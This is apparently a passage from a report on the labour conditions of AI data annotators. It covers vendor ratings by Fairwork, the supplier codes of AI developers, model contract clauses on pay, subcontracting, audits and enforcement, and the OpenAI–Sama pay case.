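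A named living-wage method is a good start, but the vendor may not have applied it properly. Sama, which has more than 3,000 workers in Kenya and about 300 in Uganda, said it based its wages on the Anker method, a well-known way to estimate living wages. Fairwork (2025), a research project based at Oxford that rates employers, reported two problems that a payslip would not have revealed. Sama's calculation left dependants out of the cost of food, and annotators said that compulsory meetings, wellness sessions and the correction of earlier tasks could fall outside their paid hours.

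The Partnership on AI suggests a timed run-through and asks whether the timing includes reading the instructions. It matters who does the run-through, because an engineer who wrote the instructions will finish sooner than an annotator seeing them for the first time. The Partnership also asks whether a vendor's pay calculator relies on assumptions that the buyer needs to correct.

A vendor's answer about recruitment should cover every company in the chain, but a vendor that relies on partners may not know enough to give one. Humans in the Loop is a Bulgarian firm that offers annotation work to refugees and people in conflict zones, mostly through local organisations. Alyanak, Brittain and colleagues (2025), in *Fairwork AI Ratings 2024/5 Who Powers AI?*, found that the firm required these partners to give each annotator a form stating the project's terms but had no way of checking that they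 did, so some annotators may never have seen the terms. The firm now collects the signed forms and pays a partner only after resolving any discrepancies. A buyer could ask a vendor for a sample of such forms with the names removed.

Location matters because living costs differ within a country. In August 2025 Sama set its lowest monthly salary at 918,482 Ugandan shillings in Kampala and 850,814 in Gulu, a difference of 8%. A vendor that knows only the country has to guess which figure applies. Headcounts by city are enough, and a buyer has good reason not to ask for more. To protect their interviewees, Alyanak and colleagues kept even the list of their locations secret.

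A vendor can truthfully say that it never withholds wages and still mislead a buyer about what annotators receive. Managers at Humans in the Loop could have said this, but taxes, bank fees and currency conversion reduced what annotators received from the firm's minimum rate of €4 an hour. One annotator put the loss at about 25%. When the firm asked a random sample of annotators how much they had received, it found that people in some places could be losing up to 40%.

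A buyer should also ask about unpaid waiting time. Sama's annotators can be "benched" between contracts, without wages or benefits. Fairwork (2025) found a similar practice at Appen's Philippine office, which puts annotators on unpaid "mandatory time off" when a client has too little work.

The Partnership on AI asks for a year's figures on departures, split between people who quit and people the vendor let go for poor performance or misconduct. Many annotators who leave fit neither group. At Appen's Philippine office, employment contracts end with the project, and a vendor could leave people who go at that point out of its attrition rate. Nobody formally leaves a crowdwork platform, so it is more useful to ask what share of the people active in one month are still getting work six months later. Even when attrition really is low, it may only mean that people have few alternatives. Nearly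 half of the Appen annotators who answered Fairwork's survey had been there for three years or more, and the company offered them no permanent contracts.

A small research team may lack the bargaining power to obtain payslips or a list of subcontractors. It can still commission a paid pilot on the condition that it may ask the annotators at the end how they got the job, how long the work took in total, and how much they were paid. Their answers are better evidence than the vendor's, though the vendor can choose its most contented annotators for the pilot.

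### How Microsoft vets its suppliers

Large buyers cannot question every supplier closely. Microsoft bought goods and services from more than 16,000 direct suppliers in the year to June 2025. According to its *Human Rights Transparency Report* (2025), it sorts them by risk. New suppliers in some categories fill in a questionnaire about themselves, while in other, high-risk categories Microsoft assesses suppliers itself, including through audits, before hiring them. The report does not disclose which treatment annotation vendors receive.

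In 2024 Microsoft also commissioned a human rights impact assessment of how it develops and deploys generative AI. The transparency report contains no findings about data workers from that assessment. Overall, Microsoft concluded from this and a second, company-wide assessment that its policies address its most serious risks, and that it could strengthen governance, training and its contact with the people affected.

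Microsoft's supplier audits produced 50 findings on fair compensation and 75 on working hours and rest days, but the published figures do not separate annotation vendors from hardware suppliers. The most detailed checks concern hardware. At 40 device suppliers, 18,305 workers, a third of the workforce, answered an anonymous phone survey about wages, well-being and complaints. Microsoft could run the same survey among annotators, who already work online. It also requires suppliers to give paid time off and parental leave to workers based in the United States, but this does not help annotators in Kenya or Egypt.

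BSR's *A Human Rights Assessment of the Generative AI Value Chain* notes that data vendors get less attention than the leading laboratories, although vendors' decisions also affect human rights.

### How Fairwork rates a vendor

Few buyers can interview a vendor's annotators before signing a contract, but Fairwork interviews annotators at some vendors and publishes its findings. It uses one set of principles for crowdwork platforms and another for companies that develop or deploy AI, including outsourcing firms. The AI principles cover pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. Each principle is worth two points, and a company can earn the second only if it has earned the first.

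Fairwork's researchers read the company's contracts and policies, question its managers, and then interview or survey annotators to see whether the policies work in practice. They promise the annotators confidentiality and normally pay them more than the local living wage for their time. Outside reviewers independently score an anonymised summary of the evidence, and then everyone meets to agree a provisional result. The company sees this result and can send more evidence, or change its practices, before Fairwork settles the final score. A missing point means that Fairwork could not confirm that the company met the standard, though the company may have met it.

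The three outsourcing firms that Fairwork had scored by late 2025 did well in different areas:

| Principle (first point; second point) | Sama, 2023 | Sama, 2025 | Appen, Philippines, 2025 | Humans in the Loop, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay (minimum wage; living wage) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Conditions (safe work; paid leave and a safety net) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Contracts (decent terms; secure employment) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
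| Management (fair treatment; data and appeals) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Representation (collective voice; democratic governance) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total out of 10 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

Sama invited Fairwork to assess it in 2023 and at first received no points. It then supplied more evidence and made or promised 24 changes, which raised its score to 5. Two years later the score fell to 3. Fairwork could not confirm that Sama had carried out seven of the 24 changes, and it no longer gave credit for promises alone. For instance, one-year contracts had still not become the default, although contracts now lasted as long as the annotator's project. The lower score therefore reflects stricter scoring as well as broken promises, and Fairwork found that some conditions had improved.

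Sama made or promised 22 further changes during the second assessment. It agreed to count compulsory meetings as paid time, deleted a contract term that allowed extra hours without extra pay, and raised its lowest Kenyan salary by 2%, to 30,805 shillings ($238) a month. Fairwork judged this salary to be below independent estimates of a living wage for a household with dependants.

Appen's score covers one office near Manila, where about 1,400 people did data work when the assessment began. A buyer can infer little from it about the more than one million freelancers that Appen advertises. The office pays 16,223 pesos ($278) a month, which is above the legal minimum, but only 5% of the annotators surveyed said they never worried about covering their living costs. Appen's managers argued that the local living-wage figure was meant to be compared with a whole family's income. The foundation that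 publishes the figure told Fairwork to apply it to each earner, and Fairwork did not award Appen the living-wage point.

Appen made 15 changes. It gave content moderators ten extra days of paid leave and more psychological support, stopped using a program that tracked remote workers, and removed trade union membership from the list of personal data it said it would collect. It also set up a monthly forum, held during paid time, whose members elect its leaders.

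Humans in the Loop made 14 changes and received the highest score. It raised its minimum pay to €5 an hour and no longer lets partners deduct more than 10% of an annotator's earnings for bank and conversion costs. Every quarter it now asks at least a tenth of its annotators what they were paid. It is by far the smallest of the three, with about 125 active annotators per quarter. All of them are freelancers without paid leave or job security, so the total score would mislead a buyer that cares most about stable employment.

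### How much a buyer can rely on a score

A vendor with a low score can object, with some justification, that the scoring is subjective. Sama earned its 2025 pay point largely by rewriting its overtime policy and telling staff about it, though Fairwork had no proof that annotators were now receiving the overtime pay. Sama also promised to stop managers from holding complaints against staff when their contracts came up for renewal, but Fairwork withheld the management point because the promise had not yet changed anything in practice. The two decisions are defensible, since the overtime policy was in force and the safeguard was not. Humans in the Loop similarly earned both its pay points with the help of rules it introduced during the assessment.

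How the researchers reach workers also affects the result. Sama did not let Fairwork visit its sites or survey its whole workforce, so the researchers found 32 people through unions, worker organisations, other contacts and a public call. People who answer such a call may have more complaints than their colleagues. Appen allowed a visit and sent the invitation to all its staff, which produced 129 survey responses and 14 interviews. However, people who hear about a study from their employer may be more guarded. For Humans in the Loop, the researchers had 19 survey responses and six interviews, and could not recruit from every partner. None of these samples was meant to be representative, and a difference of a point or two between vendors may reflect the researchers' access to workers as much as working conditions.

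Fairwork publishes its thresholds and explains each decision, so a buyer can disagree with a particular point and still use the evidence behind it. This makes the written explanations more useful than the total scores. They can also suggest specific questions. For example, a buyer considering Sama could ask which of the 2025 commitments are now in force and request the records.

Scores also go out of date. Fairwork finalised Sama's score in October 2025, six months before the mass redundancies that followed Meta's withdrawal. Most buyers will find no score for the vendor they are considering. Alyanak and colleagues identified 116 outsourcing firms that offer annotation or content moderation, not counting crowdwork platforms.

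### Labels, certificates and marketplaces

Vendors without an independent rating usually have a code of conduct. Appen's global code committed it to human rights and labour standards, but Fairwork could not establish, when it began its assessment, how the company applied the code in the Philippines. Sama adopted a policy on the right to join a union, yet one annotator told Fairwork that free speech existed "on paper but not in practice". A buyer can hold a vendor to a written policy, but still needs to ask who enforces it and when someone last used it.

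Nineteen of the 116 outsourcing firms describe themselves as "impact sourcing" or "ethical outsourcing" companies, meaning they offer work to disadvantaged groups such as refugees or people with disabilities. The label describes whom a vendor hires, not how it treats them. Alyanak and colleagues cite research in which such language covered up insecure work, intrusive surveillance and wage theft.

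Company-wide certificates are not much more informative. Sama and Humans in the Loop are both certified B Corporations, meaning they have met certain social and environmental standards. Sama was certified when Fairwork published its 2025 assessment, which gave the company no points for management or representation.

Fairwork has started a certification scheme for buyers that want to build its principles into their purchasing. A buyer earns the "Onboard" certificate during the first phase, while Fairwork is still mapping the buyer's supply chain and identifying risks. The "Endorsed" certificate requires a follow-up audit one to two years after the buyer has begun to make improvements, so it is the only one of the two that is evidence of change for annotators.

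Cloud marketplaces, where a buyer can hire an annotation vendor through an existing account, offer the least help with labour conditions. Amazon has advertised the vendors in its marketplace as screened for quality and security, but it advertises no comparable check on wages or recruitment. A listing may save the buyer's security team some work, but the buyer still has to ask the vendor how it pays its annotators.

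## Writing labour standards into the contract

A vendor's assurances about pay and recruitment are much easier to enforce once they are in the contract. Most contracts between AI developers and vendors are secret, but several large developers publish a summary of their terms or a code of conduct for suppliers.

### What developers publish about their contracts

Anthropic describes its terms in system cards, which report how a developer trained and tested a new model. The *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, from February 2025, mentions data labelling services and paid contractors but has no section on annotators. The Claude 4 card added one three months later. In it Anthropic committed to working only with platforms that share its belief in "fair and ethical compensation" and follow its "crowd worker wellness standards". Readers could find those standards through the Inbound Services Agreement,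 a standard contract on Anthropic's website.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has almost the same sentence, except that the standards are now "detailed in our procurement contracts". The card does not name a contract or include the text of the standards, so outsiders can no longer use it to look them up.

The older contract required vendors to "comply with the minimum expectations and consider implementing best practices", according to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, part of a university project that scores developers on openness. A vendor could consider a best practice, reject it and still comply. The report credited Anthropic with specific wellbeing standards but gave it no point for labour practices, because the company did not disclose what annotators earn. "Fair and ethical compensation" does not specify what a vendor must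 pay, and the public cannot check whether the current contracts specify it.

Other developers publish supplier codes. Microsoft (2024) calls its code a contractual requirement and gives suppliers 30 days to comply with changes. Amazon (2024) explains its standards in a manual for suppliers. Meta has adopted the code of the Responsible Business Alliance, an industry body that began in electronics manufacturing. Google and OpenAI (2026) have aligned their own codes with that code.

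| Developer | Self-employed platform workers | Minimum or living wage |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Complaint channels must be open to them; suppliers may not use platforms to avoid their obligations | Legal minimum |
| Google | Covers "contract" workers but does not name platform workers | Legal minimum |
| Microsoft | Lists agents and subcontractors among those who must follow the code | Legal minimum |
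| Amazon | Counts contractors and subcontractors as suppliers | Legal minimum, with encouragement to consider basic needs |
| Meta | Covers every type of worker but does not name platform workers | Legal minimum |

A legal minimum wage does little for most people on crowdwork platforms, because they are self-employed. A vendor could pay a freelancer in Nairobi $1 an hour without breaking the minimum-wage rule in any of these codes, provided the freelancer really is self-employed under Kenyan law. Under the Microsoft and Amazon definitions, a self-employed annotator might even count as a subcontractor, and so have to obey the code rather than benefit from it.

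Some published material mentions living wages, but it rarely requires vendors to pay them. Ai2, a non-profit AI research institute, writes in its code for business partners that it is "committed to providing employees a living wage". But the next sentence requires only that wages meet "legal and industry standards", and a vendor could reasonably argue that this is its whole obligation. Amazon's *Supply chain* page reports that in 2025 the company began exploring ways to help suppliers calculate fair starting wages with the Anker method, which would help willing suppliers but not require any supplier to pay those wages.

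OpenAI's code, updated in October 2026, is the most specific about annotation. It has a section on "human data services", which include labelling, ranking model answers and red teaming (trying to provoke a model into harmful output). Suppliers must disclose psychologically unsafe work during recruitment, set a reasonable pace, and not require unpaid work to meet performance targets. These rules address known problems in the trade, but the code leaves the rate of pay to national law.

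Google once went further, requiring suppliers to pay at least $15 an hour until it dropped the rule in 2024. The rule also required 12 weeks of paid parental leave and help with tuition, according to Associated Press' *Google Will Require Contractors to Offer Benefits, Minimum Wage* (2019). Google kept a code requiring safe conditions and compliance with the law, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Google scraps minimum wage, benefits rules for suppliers, staffing firms* (2024). It now describes suppliers as the employers, who set wages and all other working conditions.

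### Pay and paid time

A buyer that wants more than the legal minimum has to write it into its own contract. A lawyer would need to adapt any model wording to the law that governs the contract, but a pay clause could begin like this:

> The Vendor shall pay each Annotator at least [amount] for every hour the Annotator spends on the Project, in every pay period. Those hours include reading instructions, training, tests, meetings, corrections and any waiting the Vendor requires.

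This clause targets task rates that look adequate only when unpaid time is left out. Because it applies to "each Annotator" and "every pay period", a vendor cannot comply by meeting the floor on average while its slower or newer annotators fall below it. The vendor could still comply on paper by counting 20 minutes for a task and ignoring any time beyond that, so the contract should define hours as the time actually worked. It should also leave the vendor free to pay more than the floor, which reduces the risk that the buyer becomes a joint employer.

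Appen's *Crowd Code of Ethics* commits the company to "strive to provide above minimum wage compensation". Appen could meet that commitment by trying, even if it paid less than the minimum wage.

Late payment and refused payment need a separate clause:

> The Vendor shall pay Annotators in money within 14 days after they submit work, whether or not the Buyer has accepted the work or paid for it. The Vendor may withhold payment only for tasks on which it has clear evidence of fraud, and shall show the Annotator that evidence.

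Without the first sentence, a vendor can delay annotators' pay until the client settles its invoice, so people with little money end up financing a large company. The second sentence resembles DeepMind's rule against mass rejections without a reason, which it adopted because rejecting many tasks at once often hurts both annotators' pay and their ratings, according to the Partnership on AI's *Process and Outcomes of the DeepMind and PAI Collaboration*. DeepMind also pays people for their time unless there is clear evidence of fraud, and uses vendors only in regions where annotators receive cash rather than gift cards or vouchers.

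A vendor could credit an annotator's pay within 14 days to an online balance that the annotator cannot withdraw for another month. The contract should therefore count a payment as made only when the annotator can spend it.

### Subcontractors

A vendor that can pass work on freely can also pass on its obligations, perhaps to a company the buyer has never heard of. The buyer can require consent:

> The Vendor shall not give any part of the Project to another company or platform without the Buyer's written consent. In its request, the Vendor shall name the company or platform, the places where Annotators will work and the share of the price that company or platform will receive.

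The word "company" leaves a gap, because a vendor might treat a subsidiary, a recruiter or a local partner as part of itself and not ask for consent. The definition should include affiliates that operate under other names, as Scale AI's Remotasks does. Vendors already restrict subcontracting by their own annotators. Claru AI's *Annotator Master Services Agreement*, for example, forbids annotators to subcontract work or share accounts, and those who do can lose access immediately.

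OpenAI's code requires a supplier to identify relevant subcontractors only when OpenAI makes a reasonable request. The data rules are stricter and require advance approval for "subprocessors" that handle OpenAI's data. An annotation subcontractor would usually handle such data, so the security team may well receive a list of companies that would be just as useful to whoever oversees labour standards.

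Consent does not bind the subcontractor to anything. That takes a flow-down clause, which obliges the vendor to impose the same duties on the next company:

> The Vendor shall include these labour terms in every subcontract and require each subcontractor to do the same. The Vendor remains liable to the Buyer for any breach as if it had engaged the Annotators itself.

In its supplier code, Google asks suppliers to require compliance from their own suppliers and across their supply chains. OpenAI asks "relevant next-tier suppliers" to acknowledge and implement its code or an equivalent standard, and leaves monitoring below that tier to a risk-based process. With four companies between the buyer and the annotator, that wording could stop having much effect well before the end of the chain.

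A vendor can easily comply with a flow-down clause by copying it into a subcontract. The subcontractor may then promise to pay $6 an hour but accept a price that covers only $4. This is a reason to ask what share of the price the subcontractor receives, and to keep the vendor liable for any underpayment. A vendor that must make up the difference has some reason to check whether the price covers the promised wage.

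### Health, organising and complaints

Annotators who test models for harmful output may have to read or write disturbing material all day. Google has published unusually detailed wellness standards for content moderators, who do similar work. Under these standards, moderators should review sensitive content for no more than five hours a day but receive pay for the full shift. They should have paid wellness breaks, access to a licensed clinician during each shift, and support for at least six months after they leave. If a moderator asks to move to other work, the supplier should acknowledge the request within one business day.

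However, these standards cover only people with badge or systems access at Google. An annotator who writes hostile prompts on a vendor's own website may have neither. By February 2026, the web address that once held the standards led to Google's general supplier code, so their current status is uncertain.

A contract can cover the annotators such standards omit:

> Before an Annotator accepts work, the Vendor shall describe any distressing material it may contain. An Annotator may stop such work at any time, and the Vendor shall then provide other work or pay the Annotator at the agreed floor for the rest of the scheduled session.

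OpenAI's code also lets annotators pause or decline unsafe tasks without "loss of legally owed pay". This protects salaried annotators, but freelancers paid by the task may not be legally owed anything for a task they decline, so the model wording specifies an amount they must be paid.

A vendor could attach the same vague warning to every task until nobody reads it, or let people opt out and then quietly offer them less work. *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025) examines how to warn crowdworkers about harmful content, drawing on design sessions with 29 task designers, annotators and platform representatives. Earlier research had concentrated on employed moderators. The study found tensions between protecting annotators and meeting the needs of platforms and task designers, so a buyer should expect some disagreement over the wording of a warning.

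Fairwork's standard for AI supply chains requires companies to assess and reduce job strain as well as the risks from disturbing content. Even tasks with harmless content can cause strain if workers have to do them too fast, so a buyer that sets accuracy and speed targets should apply the contract's health clause to those targets too.

Supplier codes usually protect the right to organise as far as local law allows. This can leave self-employed annotators with little, since competition law in some countries restricts collective bargaining by independent businesses. A contract can at least stop the vendor from punishing them:

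> The Vendor shall not dismiss or exclude an Annotator, or give them less work, for joining a union or workers' group or for discussing pay and conditions with others. It shall meet representatives whom Annotators have freely chosen.

The likely breach is an unexplained deactivation after an annotator starts a group chat. A vendor can also make organising almost impossible without open retaliation, for instance by closing the project's discussion channels so that annotators can't find each other. It could also create a workers' committee and choose the members itself, so the clause refers to representatives chosen by annotators. At most of the platforms in its report on crowdwork, Fairwork (2025) found no evidence of policies for engaging with bodies that represent workers.

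An individual annotator with a problem needs a grievance channel, a way to complain and get an answer without risking their work:

> Annotators may complain to the Vendor or to [independent contact], in a language they use for work and without giving their name. They shall receive a reasoned answer within ten working days. Annotators shall not lose work or pay for complaining.

The independent contact matters when the complaint is about the vendor's own managers. In *Human Layer of AI* (Runyon, 2025), Keri Lloyd of the consultancy Article One Advisors recommends independent investigators, help in several languages and a way for buyer and vendor to resolve serious cases together. A vendor could meet the ten-day deadline by sending everyone the same polite reply and closing the case. Requiring a "reasoned" reply helps a little, but letting the annotator take an unsatisfactory answer to the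 buyer is a better protection.

### Records, audits and back pay

A buyer can enforce the pay clause only if someone has recorded how long people worked and what they received:

> The Vendor shall keep, for three years, each Annotator's actual hours, completed and rejected tasks, rates, deductions and payment dates, and the name of the company that engaged them. It shall give the Buyer these records on request, with names removed.

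OpenAI's code requires records of workers' contract terms, ages, start and end dates, and any fees paid by or to them. The list is not exhaustive, but it does not mention hours. A missing or invented record is an obvious breach, but an accurate one can also mislead. If software counts only the minutes when a task is open, its log will leave out time spent reading and waiting. Defining "actual hours" the same way in the pay and records clauses largely solves this problem.

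Records from a vendor need checking against what annotators say, and for that a buyer needs an audit right:

> The Buyer, or an auditor it appoints, may inspect these records at the Vendor and every subcontractor, and may speak with Annotators in private. The Vendor shall not choose whom the auditor interviews or ask Annotators what they said.

Google and OpenAI both require suppliers to cooperate with audits. In annotation, interviews with annotators matter more than access to a building, since much of the work is done at home. Vendors often resist audit clauses because they owe confidentiality to other clients. This concern is legitimate, but an auditor can address it by signing a confidentiality agreement and looking only at the buyer's project. A contract can forbid vendors from coaching annotators before interviews but can't reliably prevent it, so a vendor acting in bad faith could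 still do this while opening every file to the auditor.

If an audit finds underpayment, an ordinary commercial contract might give the buyer a discount. The annotators would receive nothing. A remedy clause should put them first:

> If an Annotator has received less than this Agreement requires, the Vendor shall pay the shortfall within 30 days, even if the Annotator has left. The Buyer shall bear the part of the shortfall that its own breach or late changes caused.

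OpenAI's code requires suppliers to cooperate on "reasonable remediation steps within a mutually agreed timeframe". A vendor can agree to a timetable and raise pay from next month without compensating anyone for last year's underpayment. If it does offer back pay, it might notify former annotators only through accounts it has already closed. The contract could require at least two attempts to reach each person by other means. It could also require unclaimed money to go to a fund for annotators rather than back to the vendor.

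In its draft guidance, the Partnership on AI also asks what penalties and rewards should apply to welfare standards and how other buyers might learn of them. If a penalty is confidential, the vendor's next client will not know about it. A buyer and a vendor could agree to publish the results of a serious investigation, but few vendors are likely to accept that from a small buyer.

### What the buyer owes in return

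These clauses all put duties on the vendor, but the buyer's decisions can make those duties impossible to fulfil. Suppose a project needs 5,000 hours of annotation and a vendor has trained 50 people for it. Each person has 100 hours of work, which takes two and a half weeks at 40 hours a week. If the buyer then wants everything in ten days, each person must work ten hours a day without a day off, or 70 hours a week. The codes of OpenAI and Google set a normal limit of 60 hours a week and require a weekly rest day. The vendor must break those rules, miss the deadline or bring in people it has had no time to train, perhaps through a subcontractor.

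Neither code commits the buyer to anything on price, volume or deadlines. Runyon calls for shared responsibility, with fair rates, predictable volumes and realistic timelines, and for buyers to help pay for audits, mental health support and safety measures. Runyon also asks buyers to examine whether their payment schedules and contract terms push vendors to cut corners.

The best-known model for such an arrangement comes from a working group of the American Bar Association, which drafted clauses to protect workers in international supply chains. The first version, from 2018, placed most of the burden on the supplier. The second, from 2021, replaced the supplier's guarantee of perfect compliance with a duty on both sides to carry out due diligence. Under this version, the buyer also agrees to responsible purchasing practices, including a price that takes account of the cost of decent working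 conditions. If the contract is breached, repairing harm to workers comes before the buyer's usual remedies.

In practice, that change can make it easier for suppliers to report abuse. A supplier that has guaranteed there is no abuse has a strong incentive to hide any it finds. If the contract instead requires it to look for problems and report them, an honest supplier can disclose an underpayment without admitting that it broke a guarantee.

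The clauses were written with goods in mind, so an annotation buyer must adapt them. Cancelled orders, for instance, become paused projects. A version for annotation might read:

> The Buyer shall pay a price that covers the cost of these labour terms and set deadlines that Annotators can meet within agreed working hours. It shall give 14 days' notice of any large change in volume. If it pauses work with less notice, it shall pay for the hours already scheduled, and the Vendor shall pass that money to the Annotators.

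The last sentence would have helped Katya, whose Mercor project stopped two days after she began. Notice also has to reach the annotators themselves. The Partnership on AI suggests asking how far in advance annotators learn of extra hours and whether they can refuse them without negative consequences.

Buyers can reasonably object that research plans change quickly, and a laboratory may not know in March how many comparisons it will need in April. A vendor could also blame every breach on the buyer's schedule. Paying for scheduled hours limits the first problem, because the buyer can still change its plans but bears the cost that would otherwise fall on annotators. To address the second, the contract should require the vendor to object in writing when it receives an unrealistic request. A vendor that accepts a deadline without comment should not be able to wait until after an audit to complain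 about it.

A vendor can also exploit the buyer's duties by collecting a higher price and keeping the difference, so the price commitment works only in combination with the pay floor and the records.

### Confidentiality and the right to complain

Secrecy can undermine many of the contract's protections. OpenAI, for example, runs a public site that accepts anonymous complaints about work connected with the company, but it is little use to annotators who know the project only by a code name, or who have signed an agreement not to name the client or describe the tasks.

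Some agreements also make their own terms confidential. RBUS's *Read Before You Sign*, an anonymous website for people considering AI contract work, warns that this is common and makes it harder to alert others. The site is weak evidence of how common the practice is, but an annotator who cannot show anyone the contract cannot ask others whether it allowed a deduction.

OpenAI's code forbids suppliers to prevent or discourage reports to OpenAI, a government authority or another legally protected channel. That is a useful exception, though it does not clearly extend to a union, a fellow annotator or a therapist. A fuller exception would belong in the annotator's own agreement with the vendor:

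> Nothing in this or any earlier agreement stops you from discussing your pay and working conditions with anyone. You may name the client and describe the work to the client, a public authority, a lawyer, a union, a doctor or a counsellor, as far as your complaint or treatment requires. You may not otherwise disclose datasets or unreleased products.

The buyer should require this wording in its contract with the vendor and ask to see it in the agreement that annotators sign. A promise between the two companies does not help an annotator who has signed a stricter agreement. An exception does not help either if it appears late in a long document written in a language the annotator reads with difficulty.

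Buyers have secrets worth protecting, and the exception keeps datasets and products confidential. A buyer that will not reveal even its name can still receive annotators' complaints by appointing an independent service that takes reports by project code and forwards them to the right client. This arrangement requires considerable trust in the service and makes it hard to check whether the buyer ever answered.

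### Who can enforce the contract

The buyer can sue a vendor that breaks these terms, but often has little reason to. If annotators are underpaid but the labels are good, the buyer has lost nothing that a court would readily compensate. The annotators have lost wages, but they are not parties to the contract between the buyer and the vendor.

Common-law systems traditionally let only the parties enforce a contract, but many now make exceptions. Under England's Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999, an outsider can enforce a term if the contract expressly allows it. They can also enforce a term that is supposed to benefit them, unless the contract shows that the parties did not intend them to enforce it. American courts likewise ask whether the parties meant to benefit the outsider. Commercial contracts often include a standard sentence denying rights to anyone else, and a buyer may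 sign one without noticing that it prevents annotators from enforcing the labour clauses.

A limited right could replace that sentence:

> Each Annotator may enforce the clauses on pay, prompt payment and back pay directly against the Vendor. No other person may enforce this Agreement.

A pay clause that annotators can enforce themselves would give them a claim to a pay floor above the legal minimum, whether or not they are employees. Annotators know about a missing payment long before the buyer does and have a stronger motive to pursue it. A vendor that already pays properly would give up very little by agreeing to the clause.

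Letting annotators enforce the contract themselves has drawbacks for more than just the vendor. Thousands of people in dozens of countries could bring claims under a contract governed by a single country's law. The vendor may raise its price to cover the risk, and a buyer that fears being drawn into the litigation may write weaker standards. The parties might also find it harder to change a term that annotators have relied on. Annotators would also need to see the relevant clauses, since they can't enforce rights they don't know about.

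It also matters whether annotators can enforce the contract against the vendor, the buyer or both. In *Doe v. Wal-Mart*, the suppliers' promise to treat workers decently did not make the retailer liable to those workers. If a buyer promises to pay for scheduled hours, annotators can claim that money from the buyer only if the contract also gives them a right against the buyer. Few buyers would agree to that, and their lawyers would probably raise joint employment again.

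A simpler solution is for the buyer to require the vendor to put the pay floor, payment date and confidentiality exception in each annotator's own contract. The annotator can then enforce the terms as a party to that contract, without third-party rights. This also works through several layers of subcontractors, provided the company that engages the annotator uses the required wording. For most buyers this is the better choice, with a limited third-party right as a fallback.

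Neither option helps much if the annotator has given up access to a court. HumanSignal, which makes annotation software, includes an agreement to arbitrate in its terms for annotators. In arbitration, a private decision-maker hears the dispute, and the process sometimes costs more than the unpaid wages. Fairwork's standard for platforms rules out contracts in which workers waive reasonable legal recourse. Fairwork found no evidence of policies that met this standard at most of the crowdwork platforms in its 2025 report. A buyer should therefore require the vendor to exempt pay claims from arbitration, or to pay for the arbitration and hold it where the annotator lives.

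Few people will sue over $200, even with a clear right and a local court. Unions can bring claims for them if the unions are parties to the contract. After the Rana Plaza collapse, clothing brands and unions signed the 2013 Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, which let the unions take a brand to binding arbitration. Two international union federations brought cases against two brands, and in 2018 one brand agreed to pay $2.3 million, most of it to repair unsafe factories. No annotation buyer is known to have signed a similar agreement. Organising is harder for annotators than for factory workers, who share a building and usually know whose clothes they are making.

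## Setting a price and checking what reaches the annotator

A contract can set a pay floor, but the buyer still has to choose the amount, pay the vendor enough to cover it and find out whether annotators receive it. Three figures are easy to confuse. The price is what the buyer pays the vendor. The advertised rate is what the vendor offers annotators. Effective hourly pay is what an annotator earns divided by all the time the work takes, including unpaid reading, testing and waiting. Only effective hourly pay can be compared with a wage, but buyers are less likely to see it than the other two figures.

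### From a price per item to an hour's pay

For annotators who earn a fixed amount per item, the calculation is:

> effective hourly pay = rate per item × share of items accepted × (60 ÷ minutes per item) × share of working time that is paid

Suppose the buyer pays $3.00 an item and the annotator gets $1.00 of it. Both companies expect an item to take 6 minutes, so an annotator should finish ten in an hour and earn $10. Once the project starts, items really take 7.5 minutes. The vendor rejects 10% of them and pays nothing for those. A fifth of working time goes on instructions, tests and waiting for tasks, all of it unpaid. That leaves 48 minutes in each hour for items, enough for 6.4 of them, of which the vendor accepts 5.76:

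> $1.00 × 0.90 × (60 ÷ 7.5) × 0.80 = $5.76

Nobody has cut the rate, and the buyer's invoice still shows $3.00 an item. But the longer items reduce the annotator's pay from $10 to $8, the rejections reduce it to $7.20, and the unpaid time reduces it to $5.76. Because these losses multiply, pay can fall this far without any single loss looking alarming.

To earn $8 an hour under the same conditions, the annotator would need about $1.39 an item. If the vendor kept its $2.00, the buyer's price would rise 13%, to $3.39. The vendor could also leave the rate at $1.00 and pay for rejected items and the unpaid fifth of the time at the same hourly value. Pay would then also reach $8 an hour, because only the slower pace would still reduce it.

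The average also hides differences between people. Under these conditions, someone who needs 10 minutes an item earns $4.32 an hour, and someone who needs 5 minutes earns $8.64. A pay floor that protects every annotator therefore requires either individual top-ups or a rate high enough for slower people to reach the floor.

For annotators on an hourly rate, the shorter calculation is to multiply the rate by the share of working time that is paid. Both calculations stop at the vendor's payout, and annotators may lose more before they can spend the money. One Egyptian annotator told Raymond and colleagues that a card for receiving payments cost 120 Egyptian pounds (about $2.50) to set up and around 15 pounds every three months. In the same survey, 120 people had used unofficial intermediaries in the United Arab Emirates to get money that platforms owed them. Fixed fees take a larger share of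 small earnings, and nearly half of the respondents who reported their earnings had made less than $30 in the previous month.

### OpenAI's contract with Sama

The best-known gap between price and pay dates from 2021 and 2022. OpenAI hired Sama, whose annotators in Kenya labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence for a tool that would detect such content in ChatGPT. Perrigo (2023) reported in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* that the contracts set a price of $12.50 an hour, while the annotators took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour. The evidence came from payslips, other internal documents and interviews with four Sama employees.

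Most of the roughly three dozen workers were junior "agents", who earned a basic salary of 21,000 Kenyan shillings ($170) a month, plus about $70 because the material was explicit. On nine-hour shifts this came to at least $1.32 an hour after tax, or $1.44 for an agent who exceeded every target. Senior staff who checked the agents' work could earn up to $2 an hour. Kenya had no universal minimum wage, but the minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour. Sama cancelled the work in February 2022, eight months early. Most of the team moved to other projects without the extra $70, and others lost their jobs.

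Sama disputed the pay figures. It said workers could earn $1.46 to $3.74 an hour after tax, but would not say which jobs paid near the top of that range. It also said the $12.50 had to cover infrastructure and the salaries and benefits of annotators, quality analysts and team leaders. OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health support.

The price was six to nine times what the annotators took home, but Sama did not necessarily keep all of the difference as profit. The difference also had to cover the workers' taxes and Sama's other costs, which may have included part of a supervisor's time for each hour of annotation. An outsider cannot tell how much was overhead and how much was margin without seeing Sama's accounts.

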